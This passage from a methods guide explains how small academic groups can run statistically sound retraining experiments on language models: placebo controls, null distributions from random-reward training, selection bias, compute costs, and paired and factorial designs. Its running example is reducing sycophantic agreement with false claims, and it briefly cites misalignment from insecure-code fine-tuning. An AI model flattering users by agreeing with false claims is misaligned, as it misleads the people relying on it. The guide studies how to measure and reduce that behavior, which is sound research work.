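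When the team deletes pairs, the matching control is to delete an equal number at random. With a fixed number of passes through the data, fewer pairs also mean fewer updates, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that the length of training can determine whether a bad behavior appears. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) uses this control for models that make predictions from tables, comparing random removal with removal of the training tasks that seem most responsible for a behavior. A stricter version draws the random tasks from the same category as the suspected ones. For flattery, the first comparison would test whether pairs involving a user's opinion matter at all, and the stricter one would test whether the team identified the most harmful of those pairs.

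Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* how much such controls can change a conclusion. In four models of 1B to 7B parameters, they studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would affect a behavior, to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. They then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses, and did the same to random sets of equal size. They defined the behavior with 300 questions that appeared in neither the training data nor the final test.

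Deleting or upweighting the selected examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, with no reliable advantage over doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the selected examples so that the responses declined to answer made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to answer made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples. The selected examples therefore mattered, but a team that tried only deletion would have found little evidence of this.

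The right placebo depends on the claim. Luo and colleagues' randomly chosen examples were also given responses that decline to answer, so that arm also trains the model to abstain. This makes it a proper control for testing whether the selection of examples matters, but a poor one for testing whether the new responses matter. The second test needs an arm with equally extensive rewrites unrelated to abstention.

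### Training on rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues reported that some models get better at math even when their rewards are random. To study this, Mao and colleagues later ran what was in effect a very large control experiment. They trained models with GRPO and rewarded each answer according to a coin flip, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct.

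The largest comparison started from a late OLMo-2 checkpoint that solved 20.5% of the 200 arithmetic problems. Both conditions replaced the training questions with random tokens. One kept the surrounding instruction to solve a math problem, and the other made the whole prompt random. Each condition had 32 seeds, with 500 updates per run. The standard deviations below come from the individual scores.

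| | Random tokens with the math instruction | Random tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, ignoring direction | 12.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Average change, counting direction | −3.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Standard deviation of final scores | 16.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Runs that gained more than 10 points | 4 | 0 |
| Runs that lost more than 10 points | 12 | 0 |
| Runs that ended at 5% or lower | 8 | 0 |
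| Best final score | 68.5% | 23.0% |

With the instruction, one run more than tripled its accuracy even though its rewards were random, but the average run got slightly worse. The results were similar for ordinary math questions, with three large gains, 18 large losses and a best score of 78%. On Qwen2.5-7B, four of eight runs with the instruction gained more than 10 points and one fell to zero.

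These scores form a null distribution, the range of results that occur when the supposed cause is absent. A team can compare a real result with it directly. If b of N placebo runs do at least as well as the real run, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

Suppose a single run with a new reward reaches 35%. Four of the 32 random-reward runs with the instruction did at least that well, so p is 5/33, or 0.15. None of the 32 runs without the instruction did, so against them p is 1/33, or 0.03, the lowest value that 32 placebo runs can give. Because p depends on the setup, a placebo arm has to match the real one in its prompts, starting model and length of training, and a null distribution from someone else's experiment is a poor replacement.

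A real effect can still stand out from a wide null distribution. Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers in an earlier set of five runs from the same checkpoint, and four finished at 98% or higher, above every final score in the random-reward runs. The fifth ended at 21.5%, so an experiment with only one run could have missed a very large effect.

Preference training with a few percent of the labels changed is a much milder intervention than coin-flip rewards, and its null distribution is probably narrower. Comparing the two prompt types also doesn't isolate the instruction's effect, because the random tokens came from differently filtered lists. In retraining experiments too, a run can improve a great deal for reasons unrelated to the supposed cause, and it is hard to guess how much without running the placebo.

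### Choosing the checkpoint, seed or metric afterward

Even a good test gives inflated scores if the team uses it to choose which result to report. Random-reward training shows this clearly, since any apparent benefit from the reward must be due to chance. One such run reached 86% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%, so a team that kept the best checkpoint could have reported a gain of more than 65 points. Choosing the best seed inflates scores in the same way. If one run in eight gains more than 10 points by luck, a team that trains eight and reports the best has a 66% chance of reporting such a gain.

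The choice of metric can affect the result just as much. The highest-scoring random-reward run on OLMo-2 solved 86.5% of the problems when the scorer accepted answers in any format, but scored zero when the scorer required the format specified in the instructions.

Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates that score more when the test is small. Verma picked a search agent's checkpoint using about 36 questions per dataset, where it scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another. On 500 questions each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. If ten checkpoints are equally good, with true scores near 50% and independent errors, the top score will be about 13 points too high on 36 questions and 3 points too high on 500. Real checkpoints are tested on the same questions and make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

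Applying the same selection rule to both arms helps reduce selection bias but may not remove it. The best of three runs scores about 0.85 standard deviations above the average run. If the standard deviation is 5 points in one arm and 2 in the other, picking the best of three in each creates a difference of about 2.5 points between arms with identical averages.

Before seeing any test results, the team should write down the seeds, the number of updates, the main metric, and how it will treat failed runs. If it wants to choose a checkpoint by performance, it should use a separate set of development prompts and use the final test only once. It should also keep the scoring script unchanged and use it for every model. Verma has two 500-question evaluations of the same checkpoint, with average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, and Verma hasn't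 been able to say which score is right.

A team can fix its main analysis in advance and still explore. Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons for one experiment before its formal runs, and only one remained significant after correction for the other five. They chose the rest of their tests after seeing results, 290 in all, and reported corrections for the whole set. The difference in average absolute change between the two kinds of random prompt remained significant by a wide margin after correction. A team that finds something unexpected can treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new runs with new prompts.

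## What a small academic group can establish

A group that rents one or two GPUs can usually afford the runs for a claim about one base model. Twenty preference-training runs cost roughly $1,000 in compute. How much the group can learn from them depends on how it divides them among experimental arms and how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

### What a run costs

Most academic groups train with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For each weight matrix W that LoRA modifies, the model uses

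W + (α/r) · B · A

LoRA freezes the weight matrix W and trains only the matrices A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 to 64, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B normally starts at zero and A at random values, so training starts from exactly the base model. Ordinary training of an 8B model needs roughly 128 gigabytes for weights, gradients and optimizer state, which is more than one 80-gigabyte GPU holds. With LoRA, the frozen weights take about 16 gigabytes, and the rest fits easily on the same GPU.

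Four GPU-hours is a reasonable estimate for training a reward model with LoRA, because similar fine-tuning runs take about that long. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) trained 108 LoRA models of 3B to 8B, which took an average of 3.1 to 3.8 hours each on one A100. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), runs on 1B to 3B models took two to six hours on one newer GPU. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) needed about 20 GPU-hours for each LoRA run with DPO, including evaluation. For GRPO on math with a 4B model, Verma gives a planning figure of 28 hours on one H100. RLHF with a learned reward model can take far more GPU time; the corrected runs by Chandna and colleagues took about three days on eight A100s.

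The table prices all of these at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate for an H100 in December 2025 according to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025).

| Kind of run | 1 run | 10 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with LoRA | 4 hours, $8 | 40 hours, $80 | 160 hours, $320 |
| DPO with LoRA, including evaluation | 20 hours, $40 | 200 hours, $400 | 800 hours, $1,600 |
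| GRPO on math, 4B model | 28 hours, $56 | 280 hours, $560 | 1,120 hours, $2,240 |
| RLHF with a learned reward model | 576 hours, $1,152 | 5,760 hours, $11,520 | 23,040 hours, $46,080 |

GPU prices vary a lot. The experiments in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cost $88.60 for 109 hours on rented consumer GPUs, or about 81 cents an hour. That total covered the pilots, the main experiment with up to ten seeds per condition, and every follow-up. The eight-GPU Amazon machine in the kernel-evidence study cost about $22 an hour, which is $2.74 per GPU if all eight are busy and $22 if only one is.

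Training is also only part of the budget. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), a DPO project with LoRA, evaluation took 294 GPU-hours and training took 98. OpenAI models cost the agent-safety study another $400. Verma advises adding 20% to 30% for failed runs.

Very small fine-tuning jobs are almost free. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* trained more than 40,000 LoRA models, and a run on an 8B model with 270 question-and-answer pairs took 42 seconds and cost about two cents. If a few hundred examples are enough to produce the behavior, a group can do hundreds of runs and will spend most of its money on testing the resulting models.

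*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) used about 9,650 hours on older A40 GPUs for supervised fine-tuning and DPO across many combinations of model, task, data source and budget. The same hours would cover several hundred repeated runs of a smaller experiment. For a group with that much compute, the number of questions it studies at once limits its claims more than the compute needed for each run.

### Sharing one baseline

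Suppose the team in the running example wants to test four changes to its preference data, with eight runs per arm. Four separate experiments take 64 runs. Comparing all four changes with the same eight runs on the unchanged data takes 40.

The shared baseline should get more runs than each change because every comparison depends on it. With k changes and a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is lowest when the baseline has about √k times as many runs as each change. For four changes and 40 runs, twelve baseline runs and seven for each change give a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.5 for an equal split. The drawback of sharing a baseline is that its error affects every comparison. If the baseline models happen to flatter more than usual, all four changes will look better than they are.

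It makes sense to run part of the baseline first, to estimate σ before paying for any other runs. The remaining baseline runs should be mixed in with the other arms, so that a software update or a different machine can't affect one arm alone. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* handled the machines well by dividing each batch of runs among them by seed, so that each machine trained every condition for the seeds it received.

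### Pairing runs by seed

The team can also give the same seeds to both arms and analyze the difference within each pair. Let ρ be the correlation between the two arms' scores across seeds. A difference within a pair has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the number of pairs needed is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · 2σ²(1 − ρ) / Δ²

If ρ is 0.5, pairing halves this number. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the one for independent arms, and pairing slightly reduces power because a paired t-test estimates the noise from n differences instead of 2n scores. Detecting an 8-point effect when σ is 5 takes eight runs per arm if the arms are independent. A paired design takes nine pairs if ρ is zero, six if it is 0.5 and four if it is 0.8.

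Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a paired test on real training runs in *PolicyLong*. They trained a 3B model to handle long texts, using either the original model to select the training documents once or the current model to select them again at each stage. They averaged the scores over several text lengths on RULER, a long-context benchmark.

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
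| Documents chosen once | 74.93 | 75.15 | 74.84 |
| Documents chosen again at each stage | 76.67 | 76.60 | 76.65 |
| Difference | 1.74 | 1.45 | 1.81 |

The mean difference of 1.67 is 15.1 standard errors in a paired analysis (p ≈ 0.004) and 17.7 in an unpaired analysis of the same six scores. Pairing gave the smaller figure because the two arms' scores were negatively correlated (about −0.84), with the highest-scoring seed in one arm scoring lowest in the other. Three pairs are far too few to estimate the true correlation ρ, so this doesn't show that pairing is harmful. The result is convincing because the effect is about ten times the larger of the two arms' standard deviations, and either analysis would have found it.

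ρ is high only if a seed has much the same consequences in both arms. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, went to great lengths to achieve that. They wanted to measure what happens when one passage is missing from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 seeds they trained one GPT2-small model on everything and 50 models with one passage removed, 2,550 runs in all. Within a seed, the runs shared their initial weights, the order of the data and the division into batches. When a passage was missing, its batch shrank from eight passages to seven and every later batch stayed the same. The team also turned off dropout, a source of randomness inside the network, and forced the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order. One full-data model per seed served as the baseline for 50 comparisons, so the design combines pairing with a shared baseline.

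Relabeling 5% of the preference pairs disturbs training much more than removing one passage. Deleting pairs disturbs it even more if the code then reshuffles the remainder, because the same seed no longer gives the same order. In reinforcement learning, the two runs soon train on different data, because one changed observation alters the learner, which then collects different observations. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. In one of its examples, the effect of the change has one sign if later data is held fixed and the opposite sign if it can vary. Same-seed pairs therefore probably diverge under PPO or GRPO, and ρ will often be near zero there.

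Pairing is most promising for DPO on a fixed dataset, with a few labels changed and everything else in its original order. Even then, a group should plan as if ρ, the correlation between paired runs, were zero. Using the same seeds in both arms takes no extra compute, but the group has to choose between a paired and an unpaired test before seeing the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever test gives the smaller p-value.

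### Testing several changes in the same runs

A factorial design switches several changes on and off independently, so every run provides information about every change. With four changes there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The team might relabel the suspect pairs (A), balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers (B), remove duplicate prompts (C) and add examples of polite disagreement (D). It trains one run on each combination. Eight of the 16 runs include A and eight don't, and the two groups contain the same mixture of B, C and D. The effect of A is therefore

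average of the 8 runs with A − average of the 8 runs without A

The same 16 scores, grouped differently, give the effects of B, C and D.

| Design for four changes, σ of 5 points | Total runs | Standard error of each effect |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate experiments, 8 runs per arm | 64 | 2.5 points |
| One shared baseline, 8 runs in each of five arms | 40 | 2.5 points |
| Factorial, one run per combination | 16 | 2.5 points |

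If the runs with A average 22% agreement and those without it average 30%, the effect is −8 points, or 3.2 standard errors. With 16 runs and four effects to estimate, the threshold is about 2.2 standard errors, so the effect is significant, and it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

The saving assumes that the changes don't interact much. The design measures the average effect of A over the other changes, and that average can hide an interaction, where A's effect depends on another change. Relabeling might lower agreement by 12 points when the lengths are balanced and by only 4 when they aren't. The average would be 8, but the experiment would probably not detect the 8-point gap between the two cases, which has a standard error of 5 points. The design also works only for changes that a team can combine, which rules out relabeling and deleting the same pairs.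 It helps less in deciding which of two changes is better, because the difference between their effects has a standard error of 3.5 points.

Jia and colleagues ran a factorial experiment but did not analyze it as one. Their method has three parts: reselecting documents with the current model, adding misleading passages that resemble the useful ones, and raising the difficulty threshold at each stage. They report all eight combinations, apparently with one run each, and mostly compare them in pairs. Averaging over all eight runs gives effects on the long-context average of about 0.40 points for raising the threshold, 0.36 for reselecting documents and 0.92 for adding misleading passages. Raising the threshold without the other two parts lifts that average by only 0.22 points. If σ is 0.16, as in the less stable arm of their seed test, the standard error is 0.23 points for a comparison of two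 runs and 0.11 for an effect averaged over all eight, so raising the threshold seems to help. That σ comes from an average over more text lengths, however, so the long-context score may be noisier.

### Borrowing from training data attribution

Training data attribution methods estimate how individual training examples affect a model. They could help a small group decide which examples to relabel, but they are an unreliable replacement for retraining. In the 2,550-run experiment, *LoRIF*'s predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of removing a passage, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method.

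The effect of a single training example is hard to measure. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) removed one image at a time from tiny training sets and found that noise often exceeded the effect. On handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the runs started from different weights and 0.025 when they shared their starting weights and differed only in how the data was split into batches. On a harder set of photographs, the figures were 0.69 and 0.49. All of these are probably too low, because the test counted the last five checkpoints of each run as separate samples. Post-training runs already share nearly all their starting weights, which helps, but a claim about a behavior should still rest on changing many examples at once.

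The field has also worked out how to correct for retraining noise. A standard test of an attribution method trains models on many random subsets of the data, then correlates the method's predictions with the results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the variance of the results, when each subset has R runs, as

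variance of the averages = σ_F² + σ_ε² / R

σ_F² is the true variance between subsets and σ_ε² is the retraining variance. Two or more runs per subset are enough to estimate σ_ε², and subtracting σ_ε²/R leaves an estimate of σ_F². Noise also shrinks the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε² / σ_F²

In their experiments, λ was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT. When λ is 3.43, a true correlation of 0.50 is measured as 0.24 with one run per subset and as 0.39 with five. With the correction and two runs per subset, the team reproduced the usual five-run measurement using two to five times fewer retrainings.

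A small group can use the same subtraction to screen data changes. Suppose it tries ten changes with two runs each, the ten averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and σ is also 5. The averages have a variance of 25, of which noise accounts for 25/2, or 12.5. The other 12.5 comes from the true effects, which therefore have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Since only half of the observed variance is real, a change that looks 10 points better than the rest is probably about 5 points better. The correction gives a better estimate of how much the effects vary, but it doesn't make any single average more precise, so the best candidates still need new runs.

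### Randomizing inside a single run

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) obtained thousands of comparisons from one new training run. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The developer's released run, with the same seed and otherwise the same data, served as the control.

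They then measured how much more probable each document had become. Across 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, training once on one document in a pair raised its log-likelihood by 0.0221 per token relative to the partner left out, which makes each token about 2% more probable. Thirteen pairs are enough for 80% power to detect that the model trained on a collection. The design works because training on one document mainly affects the model's memory of that document, and the partner shows what would have happened without the training.

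An experiment on flattery has no separate control within a run, because all the relabeled pairs affect the same behavior and each finished model has one agreement rate. Randomizing thousands of pairs within one run still produces only one treated model, and its agreement rate might have differed by several points with another seed.

Even in a memorization experiment, inserting some documents affects how probable the model finds others. arXiv papers that the team never inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 per token, which is more than the 0.0232 by which inserted papers exceeded their partners. Comparing each inserted paper with its partner removes this shared increase. That is correct for measuring memorization, but it would remove the effect that a team studying a general behavior wants to measure.

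An intermediate design is possible when a behavior varies by topic. The team could choose 40 topics, relabel the pairs for a random 20 of them, and compare flattery on the two halves within each model. If relabeling lowers agreement by 6 points everywhere and by another 2 on the relabeled topics, the comparison will measure only the extra 2 points. It can show that the labels matter and provide a conservative estimate of their effect, but a small or absent difference doesn't mean that relabeling failed.

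### Reducing the noise

The number of runs needed grows with (σ/Δ)², so reducing measurement noise can help more than adding training runs. Verma recommends fixed decoding, larger tests and strict scoring for this reason. A group can also remove sampling randomness by recording the model's probability of agreeing with the user instead of whether one sampled answer agreed. With 500 prompts, agreement near 30% and a σ of 5 points, test error adds little, so eliminating it would reduce the number of runs by at most 14%. If σ is 1 point, most of the variance comes from test error, and the reduction could reach 80%.

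Continuous scores matter more when a team would otherwise label each run a success or a failure. Splitting normally distributed scores at their median discards about 36% of the information, so the team would need at least 1.6 times as many runs to detect a small effect. But a continuous score can also change the claim, because the probability of agreeing might fall from 95% to 80% on every prompt while the model's most likely answer stays the same. The team should confirm any such result with the answers users would see.

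Averaging over checkpoints reduces the part of σ that comes from where a run happens to stop. Suppose a σ of 5 points combines a 4-point spread between runs with a 3-point spread between checkpoints of the same run. If the checkpoint variations are independent, averaging the scores of five checkpoints lowers σ to √(16 + 9/5), or 4.2 points, and cuts the number of runs needed by about 29%. The 4-point spread remains because all five checkpoints come from the same run. Testing five checkpoints also takes five times as much evaluation. Averaging the checkpoints' weights requires only one evaluation, but it produces a different model, so both arms have to do it.

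There is little reason to expect the same benefit from 4-bit training, because the lower spread that Verma reports for it probably reflects only how the finished models sampled their answers. The format can still save money, because a 32B model stored in 4 bits fits on one H100. In Verma's experiments at that size, the two formats stayed within 2.5 points of each other on all five benchmarks.

### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

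The main objection to this approach is that an academic group will get precise answers about the wrong models. Developers train much larger models, usually without LoRA, and a data effect that appears at 1B parameters may be absent at 100B, or vice versa.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models above 200 billion parameters. A group limited to 8B models would not have found this with that dataset, however many runs it did. Side effects can also depend on model size. Of the four models that Wei and colleagues trained, only the smallest began to agree with every false sum. LoRA can matter as well. In Verma's 14B experiments, accuracy on competition math was 45.8% before training, 46.7% after training with LoRA, and 22.2% after training all the weights. Those two runs also differed in length and number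 format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

Other effects carry over well between models. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, and the agreement rate that Wei and colleagues wanted to reduce fell in all four of their models, which ranged from 8B to 540B. Jia and colleagues repeated their comparison on a 7B model from another family, with over ten times as much training data. The long-context gain was 2.95 points at 7B and 1.87 at 3B. They report repeated seeds only at 3B, which is reasonable if σ is similar at both sizes.

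These cases suggest treating positive and negative results differently. A clear effect in a small model shows that the data can cause the behavior in at least one model, which is reason enough for a developer to test it at full size. The absence of an effect is weak evidence about larger models, because they may learn something that the small one can't.

A group can strengthen a positive result by spreading some runs over several base models. Suppose it trains one run per arm on each of five models from different developers. If the intervention had no effect, all five differences would go in the predicted direction by chance one time in 32. Similar effects across five models from 1B to 8B make a reversal at 70B less likely but don't rule it out. A 70B run takes about nine times the compute of an 8B run on the same data, so a few runs at that size may fit the budget. With two runs per arm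 and a σ of 5 points, the difference has a standard error of 5 points, so the group could notice a dramatic failure to transfer but couldn't confirm an 8-point effect.

### A plan for 20 runs

Suppose the team has an 8B base model, suspects 2,000 of its 40,000 preference pairs, and trains with DPO and LoRA. Twenty runs take about 400 GPU-hours, or 500 allowing for failed runs. That costs $1,000 plus any fees for a judge model, and takes three weeks on one GPU.

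The plan uses three arms: unchanged data, the real relabeling, and random relabeling as the placebo. It compares the real relabeling with each of the other two arms, so that arm gets eight runs and the others get six each. If the run-to-run standard deviation σ is 5 points, both comparisons have a standard error of 2.7 points. Leaving test-set error aside, each comparison has 80% power for an 8-point effect and about 40% for a 5-point one.

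1. Before training, the team writes down the main test (agreement with false claims on 500 new prompts), the number of updates, the analysis and what counts as a failed run.
2. It trains four unchanged runs. If their standard deviation is above about 10 points, it stops and looks for a steadier measure, because the other 16 runs would probably be wasted. This decision uses only the spread within one arm, so it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.
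3. It trains the other 16 runs in random order with the same software, and gives each machine some runs from every arm.
4. It compares the relabeled arm with the unchanged arm. Only if that difference is significant does it test the relabeled arm against the placebo. With this fixed order, neither test needs a correction.
5. It reports every run's score, including those of the failures.

In a hypothetical experiment, agreement averages 30% with unchanged data, 27% with random relabeling (the placebo) and 22% with the real relabeling, and the measured σ is 5 points. The real relabeling lowers agreement by 8 points relative to unchanged data, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 13.7 points (p ≈ 0.009). It lowers agreement by 5 points relative to the placebo, with a 95% interval of −0.7 to 10.7 points (p ≈ 0.08).

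| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| Relabeling these pairs reduces agreement with false claims in models trained from this base model with this recipe | Yes |
| It reduces agreement by about 8 points | Only roughly; the true figure could be 2 or 14 |
| The choice of pairs matters, beyond any change of that size | Not yet; this needs more runs |
| General ability changes by less than 2 points | Yes, if σ for that score is 1 point and the measured change is under 1 point |
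| The fix works every time | No; even eight successes out of eight would allow a failure rate of 31% |
| The same relabeling would work with PPO, with other base models or at 70B | No |

If the pilot estimates σ at about 2 points, three runs per arm are enough to detect an 8-point effect. After the four pilot runs, the team could finish the three-arm comparison with six more and use the remaining ten to train one relabeled and one unchanged model from each of five other base models.
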